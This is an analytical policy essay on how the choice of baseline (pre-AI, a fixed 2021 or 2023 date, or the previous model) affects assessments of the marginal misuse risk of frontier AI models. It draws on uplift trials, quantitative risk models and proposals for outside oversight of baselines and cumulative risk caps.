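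A small marginal risk means that a model adds little to what people could do with older technology if the baseline is pre-AI, but only that it is not much more dangerous than the riskiest models already available if the baseline is post-AI. Developers' policies often leave the choice of baseline unclear, and those that specify one differ. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, Meta looked for "net new" outcomes, meaning those that existing tools, including other companies' frontier models, did not already make possible. Anthropic used a 2023 baseline.

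Because baseline drift could make the total risk unacceptable, Chen and Alaga recommend that developers state which baseline they use, be more open about the factors that contribute to risk, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

Stating the baseline takes little effort, but preparing to reduce the total is much harder because no developer controls the total. That preparation would probably have to include defences outside the models, such as checks on who buys laboratory materials. None of the recommendations forbids a post-AI baseline, so a company could state its baseline openly and still let it drift.

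*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025), from a research centre at the University of California, Berkeley, is stricter. It accepts that comparing a model with other models can be useful, but warns that if this is the only comparison, total risk could grow exponentially as more models appear each year. It objects most strongly to developers justifying an open-weight release by comparing it with their own previous release, which it calls "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy". Meta came close to doing this when it included its own Llama 4 Maverick in the baseline for its programming model.

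Tse and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of open releases. They argue that an open model adds minimal risk if it only repeats what is already cheap and easy to get. That holds for a single release, but Raman and colleagues are concerned with a series of them.

There is no shared baseline to settle such disagreements. Ziosi and colleagues follow the usual order in risk management, in which an organisation chooses its criteria before it analyses any risk. Frontier AI companies have begun measuring without first agreeing on criteria. The review deliberately leaves the solution to the people who would have to apply it.

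A footnote to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives one of the few explicit baseline dates. A model crosses the policy's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons if it lets a well-funded team do work that would "otherwise" require one of a few world-leading specialists. The footnote explains "otherwise" with the example of a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a rival's 2026 model that could replace the specialist doesn't affect whether a model crosses the threshold. This baseline is fixed but still includes AI, since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The threshold for known weapons, which concerns people with only basic training, has no such footnote.

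### Estimating the risk without AI

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025), from the safety organisation SaferAI, sets out a way to calculate risk from a pre-AI baseline. It begins with a scenario that specifies who attacks whom and how. It breaks the scenario's risk into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage of an attack succeeds, and the damage a successful attack causes. It then estimates these figures for attackers who use little or no AI.

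They bring in AI only after that. They choose indicators, such as scores on a hacking benchmark, and ask experts how a model with a given score would change each figure. The experts give ranges, and a computer draws values from those ranges many times to produce a spread of possible outcomes. The result is a statement such as "there is a 20% chance that yearly damage exceeds $1 billion".

A simplified example with invented numbers shows why the choice of baseline matters. Suppose 100 gangs each attempt 10 attacks a year without AI, 2% of the attacks succeed, and each success does $500,000 of damage. The yearly damage is $10 million. With AI, 120 gangs attempt 15 attacks each and 3% succeed, which raises the damage to $27 million. A newer model then raises the success rate to 3.3%, and the damage to $29.7 million. That is 10% more damage than with the previous models, but nearly three times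 as much as without AI.

SaferAI's companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to scenarios such as ransomware attacks on small companies. It defines marginal risk as the risk added when every attacker in the scenario makes full use of AI. This measure counts all models together, so it still captures an increase that is spread across many small releases.

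The weak point is the estimate of what criminals would have achieved without AI. As more of them adopt AI, there will be fewer recent attacks without it to base that estimate on, and the estimate will depend more on experts' judgement. Murray and colleagues argue that numbers at least make mistakes easier to find. If a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and actual yearly losses hardly change, its makers know they have to revise it.

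### A control group without AI

There have been few biological attacks to learn from, so researchers run trials with volunteers. They specify which tools the control group may use and give the treatment group the same tools plus AI. They assign people to the groups at random and give everyone the same harmless tasks. Graders should not know who had AI. Before seeing any results, the researchers also commit to a main outcome and, if the trial will inform a release, a rule for how much help is too much.

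The treatment group should have the older models as well as the new one, so that the trial measures their combined effect.

Raman and colleagues suggest that a developer could require either the average estimate of uplift or the upper end of its confidence interval to be below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, they want a larger trial. For a small trial, the choice between these two rules can decide the result.

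*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial of this kind. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks, such as measuring liquids accurately and keeping cells alive. The tasks stood in for the skills needed to make a virus. All participants could use the ordinary internet, and 77 of them could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safeguards switched off. For the other 76, the researchers blocked AI tools, including the AI summaries in search engines, on the devices and the network.

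The preregistered main outcome was completing the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. People with AI did better on four of the five tasks, including cell culture, where 68.8% of them succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the control group. Hong and colleagues later pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

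Suppose a regulator had ruled beforehand that AI may at most double the success rate. On the main outcome, the ratio between the groups was 0.79, so AI would have passed if the rule applied to the average estimate. It would have failed a stricter rule requiring the whole interval to be no higher than 2, because the interval ran from 0.24 to 2.62. The researchers would then have needed more volunteers. They had expected 18.8% of the control group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish, but so few did that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

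*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect in work done at a computer. Ten people without a scientific background answered written questions, alternating between using AI and not using it. Another 47, who had scientific training and could program, did longer tasks either with AI or without it. The control condition allowed ordinary web searches but not AI summaries. Novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI (interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they outscored experts who had only the internet on three of the four tests with expert scores. The models working alone often did better than the novices who used them.

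These results are compatible. A chatbot can supply a written answer, but users have to keep the cells alive themselves, and in the laboratory trial both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful source. Still, a company that could choose between the two kinds of task could greatly influence the result, even with a fixed baseline. Both trials used models from mid-2025, so they can't show how much the models of late 2026 help.

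### Four models in a row

The following invented example shows when the choice of baseline matters. In a trial of a harmless stand-in task, 10 in 100 volunteers succeed with the tools of 2021. A developer then releases models A, B, C and D, and each treatment group gets the newest model and all earlier ones. A model fails if its treatment group is at least 1.5 times as likely to succeed as the baseline group.

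| Model | Successes per 100 volunteers | Against 2021 tools | Against the predecessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 1.3 times, passes | No predecessor |
| B | 17 | 1.7 times, fails | 1.3 times, passes |
| C | 22 | 2.2 times, fails | 1.3 times, passes |
| D | 28 | 2.8 times, fails | 1.3 times, passes |

The verdicts are the same for A, so a company that writes its policy at that stage may think the choice of baseline hardly matters. The verdicts first differ at B. By D, nearly three times as many people succeed as in 2021, yet the comparison with the predecessor has never produced a failure.

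The rule's use of ratios is part of the problem. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* recommends stating increases in absolute terms, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. If the limit were five extra successes per 100 volunteers, D would fail even against its predecessor, because it adds six. With an absolute limit, a floating baseline lets risk grow linearly instead of compounding. This slows the drift but doesn't stop it. In the example, the absolute limit would catch D, while a comparison with 2021 would catch B, two models earlier.

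The anchored comparison also requires fewer volunteers. By the usual statistical formula, researchers would need about 1,250 volunteers in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference between 13% and 17%. To detect the difference between 10% and 28%, they would need about 70, roughly the size of the groups in the laboratory trial. A developer that used a trial of that size to compare each new model with the previous one would probably find no significant difference each time, and could honestly report that.

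### Recreating 2021

Neither trial had a true 2021 baseline like the one in OpenAI's biology threshold. The control groups had no AI tools, but they used the 2025 internet, which included research papers and videos published since 2021 and pages written with AI. Researchers could instead give the control group an archive of old web pages, but an archive doesn't come with a working search engine. If volunteers struggled to use it, AI would look more helpful than it is.

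It is also difficult to keep control participants from using AI. Four of the 76 people in the laboratory control group said they had occasionally used it, although leaving them out did not change the conclusions. Zhang and colleagues could not rule out such use either, but most of the people answering written questions were staff paid by the hour, who had little to gain from cheating. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds that if a company releases a major new model during a trial, control participants may start using it outside the study.

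New releases affect the treatment group too. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came out during the laboratory trial, and the researchers added them to the AI group's tools. The trial therefore compared a changing set of models with a fixed control. This is reasonable for estimating the effect of AI in general, but not for judging one release.

Blocking a control group's access to AI websites doesn't remove what its members have already learned from them. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) assumes that most such studies will recruit college students who already know AI systems well. Students who learned biology from a chatbot may do better in the control group than students in 2021 would have, which makes the measured uplift too small, while students who depend on a chatbot may do worse without it, which makes the uplift too large. It is hard to say which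 effect is stronger, and both will probably grow.

A developer could run one good control trial and reuse its results for later models instead of recruiting a new control group each time. This freezes the baseline and saves money. But the comparison is then no longer randomized, so the later volunteers may differ from the earlier ones in skill or motivation. The tasks may also leak. A few participants in Zhang and colleagues' study came across some of the test questions online. Repeating a small control group every year or two would show whether the old results still hold.

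These problems mostly affect precision. An error of a fifth in the control group's success rate won't bring the measured ratio below 1.5 if the true ratio is 2.8, but it could if the true ratio is 1.6, which would reverse the verdict. An imperfect reconstruction of 2021 can therefore reveal a large accumulated increase but is unreliable for close cases.

### When a frozen baseline asks too much

Suppose someone publishes the weights of a model as capable as D. A closed model of the same ability still fails when measured against the tools of 2021, so its developer has to keep strict safeguards, even if nearly everyone who would misuse it can use the open one instead.

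This is the best argument against an anchored baseline, but it concerns what the developer should do after a model fails. The comparison with 2021 correctly shows that people can do far more harm than before. Whether a particular safeguard would reduce that harm depends on what else is available, so the developer also has to look at current models. A policy could require the developer to use a comparison with 2021 to decide whether a model counts as dangerous, then use evidence about the present to decide which safeguards are worth keeping. OpenAI's framework has roughly this structure.

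A fixed date also hides improvements in defence. In the ransomware example, suppose better backups halve the damage from each successful attack. Yearly damage falls from $10 million to $5 million without AI, and from $27 million to $13.5 million with it. The damage AI adds falls from $17 million to $8.5 million, but the ratio stays at 2.7, so the better backups make it easier to stay under a limit in dollars but not under a limit on the ratio. A trial that only counts successful volunteers can't detect the improvement, because the backups don't change how many people complete the task.

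SaferAI's approach suggests a way around this, since its baseline is attackers without AI and need not be tied to a particular year. An assessor could update the defences, the number of attackers and the value of what they steal, so that the baseline is today's world with attackers who have no AI. This is more useful than the world of 2021 for deciding how much protection people need now, but it is partly hypothetical, which gives a company more room to choose assumptions that favour it. Someone outside the company should therefore check those assumptions.

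### Reporting both baselines

The mildest remedy is to publish the result against both baselines. For model D, the developer would report that people succeed 1.3 times as often as with its predecessor and 2.8 times as often as with the tools of 2021. One trial could produce both figures with three groups: one without AI, one with the existing models, and one with the existing models and the new one. A precise comparison with the existing models would require many volunteers, so the estimate would usually be very uncertain, and the developer should report its interval too.

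Companies could start stating their baselines without waiting for a law. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) already proposes a standard for how developers report chemical and biological tests, including how they ran them and how the results affected their decisions. Statements about the baseline would fit there. Governments could make these statements compulsory, and the independent auditors that Illinois will require from 2028 could check them.

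Reporting both figures would make it much harder to call a model's risk small without saying what it is being compared with, and outsiders could follow the total from one release to the next. Reporting doesn't set a limit, though, so a company could publish a rising total for years and still release every model.

### Who may change the date

Any baseline date will eventually become outdated, but a company that can choose a new one whenever it likes has a floating baseline in practice. Suppose the developer of model D resets its baseline to the tools available after D's release. The limit, which was 15 successes per 100 volunteers when the baseline was 10, rises to 42. The next model could then help four times as many people succeed as 2021 tools did and still pass.

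An outside body should therefore decide when to change the date. It could review the date on a fixed schedule, as BIS planned to do with its limits on chips, and publish the total increase in danger since the original date so that a reset doesn't hide it. It could lower the baseline whenever defences improve. Raising the baseline should require much stronger reasons, and the existence of a dangerous open model should not be enough. The body could drop a safeguard that such a model makes useless, while still counting the added danger as an increase over the baseline.

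Several groups support having outsiders make decisions of this kind, although not specifically about dates. Raman and colleagues want governments to set the acceptable severity of harm and developers to keep their models below it. Tech Policy Press' *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* argues that private companies must not be the only ones deciding what is "safe enough". Anthropic itself writes that its recommendations for the industry would probably work best if third parties judged whether developers' safety arguments were adequate. It suggests that standards organisations and auditors could do this voluntarily at first.

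An auditor hired voluntarily could refuse to approve a new baseline date, but the company could ignore the refusal or hire another auditor. A regulator with power over releases could enforce its refusal. In the EU, the AI Office could insist on a fixed date when judging whether a developer's risk assessment is adequate, though the Code of Practice would need new wording to make this a clear rule. American state laws mostly require companies to disclose and follow their own policies, so a state could at most punish a company for changing the date secretly.

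### Capping the total

A cumulative cap limits the combined increase from all releases. This is straightforward for a single developer, which could set a limit of, say, 15 successes per 100 volunteers, against the 2021 figure of 10, and count the increases from all its models toward it. Model A uses three of the five points, and B would bring the total to seven, so the developer can release B only with safeguards that keep the total increase within five points. The developer's board could adopt such a cap immediately, and an auditor could verify it.

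A cap for the whole industry limits the total, which separate caps for each developer don't do if there are many developers. But someone has to divide the industry's allowance. If the first developer to release a model can use it all, developers have a reason to rush. If four developers share the five points equally, each gets 1.25 points. To detect an increase from 10% to 11.25%, researchers would need about 9,500 volunteers in each group, so nobody could tell whether a developer had kept to its share.

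*CENTRY* (2026) proposes a "risk budget" that limits how much risk each component of an AI system may contribute. This resembles a cumulative cap, but it covers the parts of one system rather than the products of competing companies. Dividing a budget within one system is easier because a single operator can adjust all the parts. Competitors would argue over their shares, and each would have an incentive to underestimate its own risk.

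It seems more practical to measure the industry's total directly. A public body such as the British AI Security Institute or its American counterpart, CAISI, could run a yearly trial in which one group has no AI and the other has all the AI then available. This is close to what the two trials already did. Measuring the total avoids having to divide responsibility, and it doesn't count the same help twice when two models offer it. If the total approached the cap, regulators could require stronger safeguards for every new release. Williams and colleagues warn that a gradual increase is especially plausible if no regulator or other body is watching the total.

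The institutes could measure the total without new powers over releases, but only a government could enforce the cap, and only on developers within its reach. If a foreign company published an open-weight model that used up the whole allowance in one day, the government would have three options. It could raise the cap, which would bring back the drift. It could refuse every further model that adds to the danger, even though the open model would remain available. Or it could keep the cap and spend more on defences until the total fell below the limit again. This last option would work only if the cap applied to expected harm, as in SaferAI's estimates, because better defences might never change how many volunteers complete a task.
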